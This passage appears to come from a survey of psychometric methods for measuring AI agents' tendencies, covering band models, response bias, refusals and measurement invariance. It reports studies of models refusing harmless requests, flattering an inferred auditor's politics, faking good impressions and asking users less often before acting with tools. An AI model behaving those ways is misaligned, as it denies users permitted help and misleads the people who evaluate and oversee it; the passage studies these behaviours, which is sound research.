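A = 1 / σ(sr)².

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an item that shows why the adjustments matter. An agent has to process its batch of 50 files as efficiently as possible. It can process only 10 to avoid any partnership, process all 50, or process 90, which would clear its partner's queue but might slow its own work. The item's band on cooperativeness runs from −2 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, r is 1.5, s is 1.95 and A is 1.11.

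| Agent's level | Two curves without adjustment | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (middle of the band) | 67% | 100% |
| 0 | 64% | 95% |
| 1 (upper limit) | 48% | 55% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |

Without the adjustments, an agent in the middle of the band would fail a third of the time. Raising the height alone would fix that but would also raise the success rate at the band's limits to 71%. The steeper slope brings that rate back down to 55%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that with a starting slope of 1, the success rate at the limits is between 50% and 56.6%, whatever the width of the band. An agent at either limit therefore fails almost half the time, much like an agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty.

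To estimate an agent's level, a program looks for the θ that makes its results most probable. With y = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it maximises

Σ [ y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P) ].

If an agent passes the 50-file item and fails another whose band runs from −3 to 0, the probability of that pair of results is 0.43 at level 0, 0.56 at level 0.5 and 0.48 at level 1, and the best estimate of the agent's level is about 0.55. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true level of −1.5, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues recovered −1.51. A simpler method, which averages success over all bands that contain a given level and picks the level with the highest average, gave −1.09.

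A failure on a two-sided item is ambiguous, because an agent far above the band and one far below it both fail. Recording whether the agent processed 10 files or 90 would remove the ambiguity, but the formula uses only whether the agent succeeded.

### Removing one limit

If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the band widens without end, so e^(1/r) approaches 1, s returns to a, and A and the second curve both approach 1. What remains is

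P = σ(a(θ − l)),

the two-parameter ability model, with l as the difficulty. Ability then becomes a tendency that an agent can't have too much of. Lei and Rodriguez's model for human surveys simplifies in a similar way when an item has only two possible answers.

Because the slope adjustment gives wider bands gentler slopes, removing a limit can oddly lower predicted success. For an agent at level 0, moving the upper limit of the 50-file item from 1 to 3 raises predicted success from 95% to 99%, but removing the limit lowers it to 88%. The formula also breaks down for an item that demands exact neutrality, because the band has zero width and the slope is therefore infinite.

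### The same preference on two items

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers red objects to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. In the first item, the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. In the second, the red pot still holds $100 but the blue pot holds $200. A slight preference for red can lead the agent to choose wrongly in the first item, but it would take a much stronger preference to cause the same mistake in the second.

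For example, suppose the upper limit is 0.5 for the first item and 2 for the second, with no lower limit and a slope of 4.

| | Blue holds $101 | Blue holds $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a neutral agent (level 0) | 88% | almost 100% |
| Success of an agent that prefers red (level 1) | 12% | 98% |
| Success lost through the preference | 76 points | 2 points |
| Money lost through the preference | $0.76 | $1.77 |

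This gives an exact form to the distinction between preference and bias. The preference is the agent's distance from neutral, and on a given item it becomes a bias to the extent that it lowers success below a neutral agent's:

loss = P(0) − P(θ).

On the 50-file item, a level of −1 does not lower the success rate, since agents at −1 and 0 are equally far from the middle of the band. A level of 1 lowers it by 40 percentage points.

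The result still depends on the stated standard. The preference for red causes nearly all of its wrong choices on the first item, but it loses more money on the second because the rare mistakes there cost $100 each. Like accuracy, the band model counts every failure equally.

### Setting the limits with a rubric

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set the limits of each band using a written rubric that describes each level of a tendency and gives examples. They adapted this method from ADeLe, a set of 16,108 test items that *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced. A language model had rated each item on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. To find the lower limit of a band, GPT-4.1 starts at level 0 and judges whether an agent at −1 would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time, then does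 the same for −2 and −3. It records the last level at which the answer is yes, then finds the upper limit in the same way by working upwards.

These limits can reveal a preference that all the tested agents share, as merits set from outside can. But if GPT-4.1 shares that preference, it may set the limits in the wrong places.

Rounding is another source of error, and probably moves the estimated levels towards zero by up to one level. If an agent at level 1 would usually succeed and one at level 2 would usually fail, GPT-4.1 records an upper limit of 1. The formula then treats level 1 as the point where the chance of success is 50%, although the true point is somewhere between 1 and 2.

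People could set the limits instead, although they would disagree about some, as they do about gold labels. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents under five standing instructions, from cautious to permissive, and compared their purchases with what people would authorise, scoring both overreach and excessive caution. People became more cautious when scarcity created pressure to buy on weak evidence, so a fixed amount of caution would be a poor standard there.

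### Default levels and prompted levels

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking social contact, and ultracrepidarianism, or answering beyond one's knowledge. The main text reports about 250 multiple-choice items per tendency, but the appendix lists 348 to 359. The researchers kept the items easy so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability. Twelve models, many of them small, answered both without a system prompt and with seven that asked for levels of the tendency from −3 to 3.

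The table shows the default levels of six models, with the correlation between requested and measured levels in brackets.

| Tendency | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | −0.76 (0.96) | −0.36 (0.95) | 1.11 (0.98) | −0.02 (0.96) | 1.28 (0.92) | −0.06 (0.97) |
| Risk aversion | −1.34 (0.94) | −1.34 (0.90) | −0.20 (0.98) | 0.78 (0.98) | −2.79 (0.95) | 0.83 (0.41) |
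| Extraversion | −0.22 (0.60) | −0.94 (0.86) | 0.57 (0.62) | 0.17 (0.99) | 0.59 (0.81) | −0.22 (0.30) |
| Answering beyond knowledge | −0.55 (0.97) | 0.24 (0.72) | −0.17 (0.99) | 0.20 (0.99) | −0.57 (0.95) | −0.71 (0.92) |

The correlation was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. But the correlation doesn't measure how far the prompts moved a model. GPT-4o's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge went from −1.77 to 1.34, about half the range of −3 to 3 that the prompts specified.

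Some of the low correlations come from failed estimates. GPT-4o's measured extraversion follows the prompts closely except at −3, where the estimate is 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that GPT-4o resists prompts to be introverted, but leaving out that one point raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.99.

Several default levels are doubtful as well. Llama 3.2's default level of −2.79 suggests extreme risk-seeking, but its level was only −0.27 when it was prompted to be as risk-seeking as possible. Such a prompt is unlikely to have made the model more careful. For GPT-4o and o1, the band model fitted the default answers on risk very badly (a pseudo-R² of −0.03, where 0 normally means no better than assuming a constant success rate). Their shared level of −1.34 is therefore weak evidence that either model favors risk. o1's apparent introversion is also uncertain,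 because its level of −0.94 has a standard error of 1.96.

### Does knowing the band help predict success?

The researchers then trained an assessor, a program that predicts which items a model will get right. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The first test used 360 questions about supplied passages, and half of the questions had no answer in the passage. One assessor received each question's 18 ability demands, and a second also received the question's band for answering beyond one's knowledge. Over the 27 published combinations of nine models and three prompts, the average AUROC was 0.667 for the first assessor and 0.683 for the second.

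The second test used twelve models, bands for three tendencies, and six existing benchmarks not designed around these tendencies, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the assessor had trained on other items from the same benchmarks, the bands added 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When it was tested on a benchmark that was not in its training data, they added 0.019 (p = 0.007), or about 19 more correctly ranked pairs per thousand, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain.

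This evidence is useful but modest, and it supports the annotations more than the formula. The assessors received the items' bands but not the agents' estimated levels, and they used a general-purpose learning method instead of the two multiplied curves. To test the formula, researchers would have to estimate an agent's level on one set of items and use it to predict that agent's successes on another.

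The band carries more information than its midpoint. An item on which the tendency is irrelevant and one that requires exact neutrality both have a midpoint of 0, even though they are opposites. On unseen benchmarks, replacing the band with its midpoint reduced the gain by 0.007 to 0.008, which left more than half of it.

### The battery of 28 tendencies

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 tendencies, including impatience, need for power, conscientiousness, altruism and respect for tradition. They released a rubric for each tendency and 8,376 items in total. GPT-4o wrote the items in sets, aiming each item at the boundary between two neighbouring levels, and the researchers stored the band this implied. GPT-5.1 then assigned each item a band without seeing the stored one.

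The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level on 83.2%. But even a rater that always answered "−2 to 2" without reading the items would be within one level on 67% of them, because the items use six stored bands equally often. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

Part of the disagreement may come from the rubrics' wording. For each extreme level, the rubrics describe tasks that an agent "will FAIL if their bias reaches" that level, but then state that such an agent "would still solve the task". The two readings differ by one level on where failure begins.

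Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the right band. Two OpenAI models could also agree because they share a misreading, so a sample of bands set by people would be valuable.

Every stored band in the battery also reaches one end of the scale, so an item might have a band of −3 to 2 but not −2 to 1. Each item therefore tests for too much or too little of the tendency, but not both, and the peak appears only when an evaluator combines items of both kinds. If an evaluator enters a band as written, the formula treats the end of the scale as a real limit. With a band of −2 to 3 and a slope of 1, an agent at level 3 would have only a 52% chance of succeeding on an item it should find easy. The rubrics avoid this by using "infinity" in place of 3.

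### When one level can't describe an agent

A single level also implies that an agent errs in only one direction. Bands normally contain 0 because the annotator starts from 0, so an agent on the cautious side of neutral should fail only through excessive caution. Real models can fail in both directions. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. A difference in caution alone cannot explain why Qwen2.5-7B did better on both measures, and it is evidently much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

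The two error rates had a correlation of −0.03 across all 21 models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

Stoisser and colleagues found the same distinction when they studied how agents ask questions. Changing the prompt changed how often agents asked, but didn't make them reliably better at recognising incomplete tasks. But under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of tasks with an unclear target and on none of the complete tasks. The band formula can't represent this skill because it has a slope for each item but not for each agent. Giving each agent its own slope, like the ability multiplier in the last section, would be a sensible extension.

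### From chosen answers to long runs

Prompted tendencies may also differ from natural ones. A model told to avoid risk has an explicit rule to follow, which at level 2 specifies how large an advantage the risky option needs. A preference the model wasn't told to have might appear only in some situations. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) observed natural tendencies directly in 300 long sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An evaluator would still need a band for each session to turn these rates into levels.

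The step from multiple-choice answers to action may matter even more. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when ten models would act on a user's behalf and when they would ask first. In one pair of scenarios, the user wants generated files cleared from a folder, and the agent either moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. When the models judged a proposed action, asking the question in equivalent ways changed one model's rate of choosing to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the tasks with tools than when they judged proposed actions, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

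Some of that drop may be reasonable, because the models did not see the proposed action in the tool version and could have chosen a milder one that needed no permission. Even so, a caution level estimated from the answers a model chooses could badly overstate how often that model will stop and ask. The tool tasks lasted at most three turns, so they are weak evidence about runs of several hours, in which early choices change the situations the agent meets later.

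## Response habits that look like strategy preferences

An agent might agree that it should go ahead with a task and, when asked separately, also agree that it should check with the user first. An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would call the agent bold or cautious depending on which one they asked. Repeating the question the next day would probably give the same result, because a habit of agreeing can be as stable as a preference.

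### Telling a habit from a trait

Suppose agents rate statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements describe boldness, such as "I act before I have all the facts", and half describe caution, such as "I check everything before I act". The second kind are *reversed items*, because a bold agent should disagree with them. Let θ be an agent's true boldness, b its response bias (a lean towards one end of the scale whatever the statement) and m the midpoint, 3. On average, the agent's ratings are

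bold items: F = θ + b

cautious items: R = 2m − θ + b.

| | True boldness θ | Response bias b | Average on bold items | Average on cautious items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent that leans to the upper end | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A bit of both | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

On the bold items alone, all three agents score 4. On the cautious items alone, the second agent looks cautious. With both kinds, an evaluator can recover the two quantities:

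θ = m + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − m.

This gives the second agent a boldness of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1. A few reversed items aren't enough to remove the bias if the evaluator only flips their scores and averages everything. With a quarter of the items reversed, the second agent would still score 3.5 for boldness.

### Fifty-six models on personality and risk

These formulas come from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), in which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of risk measures that includes self-reports and behavioural tasks. Large groups of people had already taken the questionnaire and the risk measures.

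The researchers looked at how the two averages, F and R, vary together. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ is −1. If they differ only in response bias, ρ is +1. In between, the share of the differences that comes from bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2.

Among 20,993 people, ρ ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five personality traits, so bias explained 9 to 16% of the variation. Among the models, ρ ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias explained 81 to 90%. Five models gave the same number to every item, but they don't account for this result, because bias still explains about 78 to 87% of the variation without them.

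The share describes differences between models, so a share of 90% doesn't mean that bias determines 90% of any one model's answer. The share can also be high when the biases are small. If the standard deviation were 0.1 points for the models' traits and 0.3 for their biases, bias would account for 90% of the variation but would typically move answers by less than a third of a point. The biases in this study were often larger than that.

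Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so Meyer and colleagues think a general eagerness to please is an unlikely cause. The bias fell only weakly with model size among the 46 open models (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, none significant). Across the measures with items of both kinds, the bias averaged 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.09 for humans.

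### Why the scores look reliable

Researchers often judge a scale's reliability by how strongly its items correlate. The usual figure, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61. For a ten-item scale this gives an alpha of 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent.

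Suppose response bias alone produced that correlation, and half of the ten items had been reversed. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 would be worded in the same direction and 25 in opposite directions. After the evaluator flips the reversed scores, the correlations for the 25 opposite pairs become −0.61. The average then falls to about −0.07, so the scale no longer appears reliable, even though the agent answers exactly as before.

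Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern across 29 scales and tasks. The share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' average inter-item correlation, compared with −0.41 for people. The correlation stayed strong when they changed the prompts, reversed the response scale or showed the models their earlier answers. A reliable score on a scale worded in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a trait in a language model.

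### From questionnaires to behaviour

The 81–90% figure comes from only the five personality scales. Of the other 24 measures, 21 are also self-reports and three are behavioural tasks, in which the model chooses between options such as gambles. In these tasks, the equivalent of a reversed item is a problem in which the risky gamble is option A instead of option B. An agent that prefers risk should switch from B to A, while one that prefers the letter B should keep choosing it.

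The tasks did no better than the questionnaires, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one of them. But three tasks are a small basis for conclusions about behaviour, and in one of them the position of the risky option varies with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. People often avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. A model that did this would keep choosing the same letter, and so appear to have a response bias.

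The study also doesn't rule out stable strategy preferences in agents. It shows that when agents pick from labelled options, the test has to vary each strategy's label and position, as the tool-choice experiments did by rotating their lists. The position terms in the extended nominal model serve a similar purpose. When an agent writes a reply freely and its strategy is labelled afterwards, the agent has no option letter or scale end to favour. But if a language model does the labelling, its own response habits can affect the results.

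Some differences between models remain after such checks. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) had models fill in blanks in short passages, with the options shuffled. One test measured false balance, which means treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one. Five developers ranked in the same order on the original items and on new items written for a reversed scoring scale, from OpenAI (least false balance) to Meta (most). However, Meta's rank is due in large part to one small model, and its Llama 3.3 70B showed less false balance than every Anthropic model tested.

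Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, provide stronger evidence that models differ in more than their response habits. They asked ten open models to rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how morally good a word is, five times each. They then split the rating of word i by model j on repetition k into parts:

y = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the part of the word's rating that the models share, βⱼ is the model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, ιᵢⱼ is the model's deviation specific to that word, and ε is noise. On average, ιᵢⱼ accounted for 16.9% of the variation, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender associations. A model's unusual ratings on one scale also helped predict its unusual ratings on the others, and did so better than other models' ratings.

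Repeated ratings of each word are needed to distinguish a model's particular view from random error. They also help reconcile this result with that of Meyer and colleagues, whose statistical model has one trait for a whole scale and therefore counts an AI model's stable reaction to a single item as noise. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these views predict how a model behaves.

For strategy choices, the meaning of β, the agent's constant lean toward one response, depends on how the evaluator codes the data. If the evaluator records whether the agent picked the first or second option, β is a response habit. If the evaluator records whether the agent asked a question or gave reassurance, and rotates the order of the options, β is the strategy preference itself, and removing it as bias would discard what the evaluator wanted to measure.

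### Leaning towards yes or no

Evaluators often ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent should escalate a case. People tend to agree with such questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on classification tasks with legal texts. Braun worded the question in three ways, asking neutrally whether a clause was valid or void, asking "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and asking "Do you disagree…?" Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

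The published counts fit another explanation better, which is that the models may have preferred the first option in the neutral version, where the same answer always came first. GPT-4o gave the second answer ("void" in this example) to 37% of the 3,394 English questions in the neutral version. It gave that answer 58% of the time in the "agree" version, where it is "no", and 57% of the time in the "disagree" version, where it is "yes". All five models gave the second answer more often in both of these versions than in the neutral one, so in the "disagree" version they said "yes" more often than their neutral answers implied. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" in the "disagree" version with the second answer in the neutral one, although the two have opposite meanings.

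Some models do lean towards one word, but which word varies by model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", including current reasoning models. Evaluators therefore have to measure the lean in each model instead of subtracting a standard amount.

### Answers that make a good impression

Reversed items don't detect *socially desirable responding*, the psychologists' term for giving whichever answer looks best. An agent that does this agrees that it keeps its promises and disagrees that it breaks them, just as a trustworthy agent would.

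Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far it can move scores. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people with known personalities. Each "person" completed the same inventory twice, once with instructions to be as honest as possible and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The researchers converted the answers into latent scores with an item response model and computed, for each trait,

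d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts,

counting shifts in the desirable direction as positive. If the scores rise by 0.6 on average and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.2, d would be only 0.5 for the same average rise. A large d can therefore reflect a very uniform shift as well as a big one.

With ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and for most of them the average effect was above 0.5. To reduce this effect, the researchers paired similarly desirable statements about different traits, such as respecting others and staying calm under pressure, and asked which one described the person better, so an agent couldn't look good by endorsing both. This reduced the effect in every model, usually to 0.5 or less.

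The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, although the correlation with the true profile mostly stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60. Telling a model to fake its answers shows how much its scores can change, but doesn't measure how much it distorts its answers without that instruction.

A test of strategy choice is fairer when the descriptions of its options sound equally sensible. If one option reads "check carefully with the user" and the other "proceed without permission", an agent may choose the first only because it sounds more responsible.

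A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which American parties disagree. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of questions. This fell to 14 to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, rose to 85 to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and barely changed for an academic auditor. An audit that asked the questions in only one way would have missed this shift. The shift may not all be flattery, because a model could misread the opening "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a role to play.

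### Declining to answer

Declining to choose is different from picking a middle option. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) model declining to answer separately from ideological leaning. They collected open-ended replies to 105 statements about American social and economic policy from two small or old models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and from versions they had trained towards liberal or conservative views. Another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement, plus "prefer not to answer".

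The first stage uses the two-parameter logistic model again, with declining as the "success" and θ as the AI model's tendency to decline. (The paper prints the curve with a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus. This must be a misprint, since the printed formula could give negative probabilities.) The second stage uses only the remaining answers to estimate a separate θ for left-right lean, with a model for ordered categories that doesn't assume equal steps between them.

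The original ChatGPT declined 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%, while the four retrained versions declined between 0.42% and 12.56%. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the original models mostly avoid taking sides and that earlier studies overstated the models' bias by forcing them to choose.

The finding that these models avoid answering is convincing, but the claim that they have little bias is less so. ChatGPT answered only about eight of the 105 statements per run, and the model determined which ones. An agent that declines whenever its answer would be controversial can look balanced on the rest. Suppose an agent declines 90 of 100 questions and answers six one way and four the other. The 95% interval for its 60% lean is roughly 26 to 88%, so it could favour either side.

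Agents also decline to act during tasks. In the study of tool privileges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped after an error and reported it. If an evaluator drops such cases, the recorded choices cover only situations in which the agent was willing to act. If one version of a test triggers more refusals than another, comparing the remaining choices can create a false difference between the versions or hide a real one.

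### Remembering the experiment

Language models learn from text that describes famous psychology experiments and their results. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many repeated that answer. An agent that does the same may tend to conform, but it may also be reproducing a result from its training text or responding as a participant in such a study seems expected to.

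Evaluators can separate these explanations by varying the prompt and the test material independently. They either name the experiment in the prompt or disguise it as a routine task, and they use either the textbook material or an altered version with the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of lines. The invented figures below show how often three agents would follow the wrong majority.

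| What drives the agent | Textbook, named | Textbook, disguised | Altered, named | Altered, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to conform | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Memory of the textbook material | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| The name of the experiment | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

An evaluator needs the disguised, altered version to isolate the tendency that would matter in ordinary use, because running only the named textbook version would not distinguish the agents.

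An experiment's name can act as an instruction. For example, an agent told that it is in a conformity study may take that as a request to conform. Giving the task a false name would help check this. Changing the test material can also change whether the agent knows the answer. If a question mentions 9,000 km before asking how long the Nile is, an agent that knows the answer should ignore the number. If the river is invented, the number is the only clue, so relying on it is reasonable.

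The same problem affects tests of strategy choice. ESConv has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen its conversations, and even its gold labels, during training. Rewriting the situations without changing which strategy fits each turn would show how much of a model's score depends on that exposure.

Hiding the purpose of a test may not always change the results. Bosnjakovic placed some test blanks among three unrelated decoys and presented others alone. GPT-5's average score was 4.653 with the decoys and 4.644 without them. The two versions used different items, so opposite changes on individual items could have cancelled out in the average.

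### When self-report and behaviour disagree

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

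So an evaluator can't rely on an agent's reports about its strategies instead of observing its choices. But when the two disagree, the evaluator can't tell from the mismatch alone which measure is wrong, because behavioural tasks can contain response bias too, as the gambling tasks showed. Language models also may not follow the human pattern.

### Controls for a test of strategy choice

- Reversed items remove a lean towards "yes" or towards one end of a scale. In half the questions, agreeing should mean choosing the strategy, and in the other half it should mean rejecting it. They don't remove the wish to look good, which calls for options that sound equally desirable.
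- Shuffled options remove a lean towards a position or letter. Showing the same situation in several orders is better than shuffling it once, because the evaluator can then also measure the lean.
- Disguised tasks, with altered material, remove the effects of a remembered experiment and of playing the part of a test subject. Varying who seems to be asking removes the assumption that every user will get the answers an auditor gets.
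- Repeated sampling separates random variation from a stable reaction to a particular situation. It can't remove a response bias, which will recur in every sample.
- A separate category for refusals prevents the evaluator from counting an agent that declines as neutral, or from mistaking the choices it is willing to make for all its choices. The evaluator should report the refusal rate for each version of the test, and check by hand any replies that a program couldn't read, since some may be refusals.
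- Checking behaviour against self-report guards against mistaking an agent's description of itself for what it does. The behavioural test needs the other controls as well, and should resemble the agent's real work, with the same tools and instructions.

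## Whether the measurements hold across model sizes and domains

With the controls from the last section, an evaluator can measure one agent in one setting fairly well. Comparing a small model with a large one, or a bargaining agent with a counselling agent, also requires the test to measure the same tendency on the same scale in both cases.

### When two scores mean the same thing

Psychometricians call this property *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition. Among test-takers with the same level of a latent trait, the answers should follow the same distribution in every group. For answers X, trait ξ and group g,

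F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of the answers. In a simple linear model, the score on item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

The intercept αᵢ is the expected score at a trait level of zero, the loading λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects the item, and εᵢ is noise. If two groups have the same loadings, researchers can compare how much the trait varies within each group, but comparing the groups' averages requires the same intercepts too.

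The same expression can give the log-odds of choosing a strategy. Suppose an agent can reassure someone or ask a question, and that for large models α is 0 and λ is 1. Small models take "reassure" to cover almost any kind reply, which gives them an α of 1 and a λ of ½. At a tendency of 0, a large model will reassure 50% of the time and a small model 73% of the time. At a tendency of 2, both will do so 88% of the time. Someone comparing the raw rates would report that small models favour reassurance, although the groups differ only in how they read the option.

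Similar average scores aren't evidence of invariance either. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one personality questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item can also average near the middle once the evaluator flips the scores on reversed items.

### Testing for invariance

Researchers test for invariance by fitting the model to both groups twice, once with equal parameters and once with some parameters free to differ between groups. The freer version always fits at least as well, so they check whether it fits better than chance would explain. If the parameters don't really differ and the samples are large, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each freed parameter. For example, if freeing five intercepts raises the log-likelihood from −1,210 to −1,202,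 twice the gain is 16. That exceeds the 5% threshold of 11.1, so at least one of the five items probably works differently in the two groups.

Researchers can't free every intercept at once, because of the ambiguity described earlier for differential item functioning. They need *anchor items*, which they have independent reason to believe work the same way in both groups. Anchors also link scales that researchers estimated separately. Suppose three anchors sit at −1, 0 and 1 on a scale for large models and at 0, 2 and 4 on a scale for small ones. Then

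small-model scale = 2 × large-model scale + 2,

and a small model with a score of 3 has the same tendency as a large model with a score of 0.5. Another anchor at 2 on the large-model scale should sit at 6 on the small-model scale. If it sits at 9, it is a poor anchor.

Matching small and large models on ability before comparing them can be impractical. If every small model scores below 40% on the matching test and every large one above 60%, no ability band contains both. Mid-sized models or partly trained versions of large ones could fill the gap. Evaluators could also match turn by turn, keeping only the turns that both models demonstrably understood.

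The shortage of independent test-takers described earlier limits these methods too. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers haven't agreed on whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a population of answers. They conclude that researchers can't assume invariance even between language models, since developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested whether item parameters estimated from school students also fit language models. The American national assessment publishes three parameters for many of its questions. Together they give

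P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

which is the two-parameter model with a guessing rate c added. For an average student (θ = 0) and a question with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2, this predicts success 42% of the time. The researchers compared such predictions with the answers of 18 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, rotating the answer options.

Real students' results correlated with the predictions at close to 1. The models' correlations were low and mostly not significant, with no clear effect of model size or family. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, the correlations were negative, so the models were more confident on the questions that children found harder. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the result is a good reason to re-estimate item parameters whenever the kind of test-taker changes.

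### Misunderstanding that looks like a preference

A small model may favor one strategy because it doesn't understand the options. Suppose a small model can't follow half the turns and on those always picks reassurance, the most familiar word on the list, but chooses by merit on the rest. Suppose also that a large model follows every turn but has a preference of 1.1 for reassurance, on the log-odds scale used earlier for item response models.

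| How often the model reassures | Reassurance worse by 4 | Equal merit | Reassurance better by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that misunderstands | 51% | 75% | 99% |
| Large model with a preference | 5% | 75% | 99% |

When the options are equally good, a moderate preference for reassurance looks the same as a misunderstanding of the options. When reassurance is clearly wrong, a model with a moderate preference will choose something else, but a model that misunderstands the options may still choose reassurance. A test that compares model sizes therefore needs some easy items, where one option is clearly better. Evaluators can also explain the options in simpler words, or ask the model what each option would lead to. A clearer explanation should reduce the small model's skew, which comes from misunderstanding, but not the large model's, which comes from preference.

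Comprehension errors also occur in large models. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested bidding in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Claude Sonnet 5 did so until one version of the instructions restated the rules as a menu, and then its bids missed its true value by 8.7 dollars on average. In 145 of its written plans, it had correctly solved a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid and bidders should therefore bid less than their value. GPT-5 did not make this error. Someone who saw only Claude's low bids could easily have mistaken the error for a preference for cautious bidding.

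The opposite mistake, taking copying for rationality, is also possible. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of auction with ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest, always bid its true value and earned the most. The researchers attribute this to rationality. But the prompt states the true value, which is also the best bid, so a model that merely repeated that number would look perfectly rational.

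The results for the game of Chicken don't follow a steady trend with model size. Each player either dares or gives way, and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. Each pairing of models played 300 independent rounds, so chance can't explain the difference. The 3B and 30B models may have given way for different reasons, but their choices alone don't show whether they did.

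### Preference questions and belief questions

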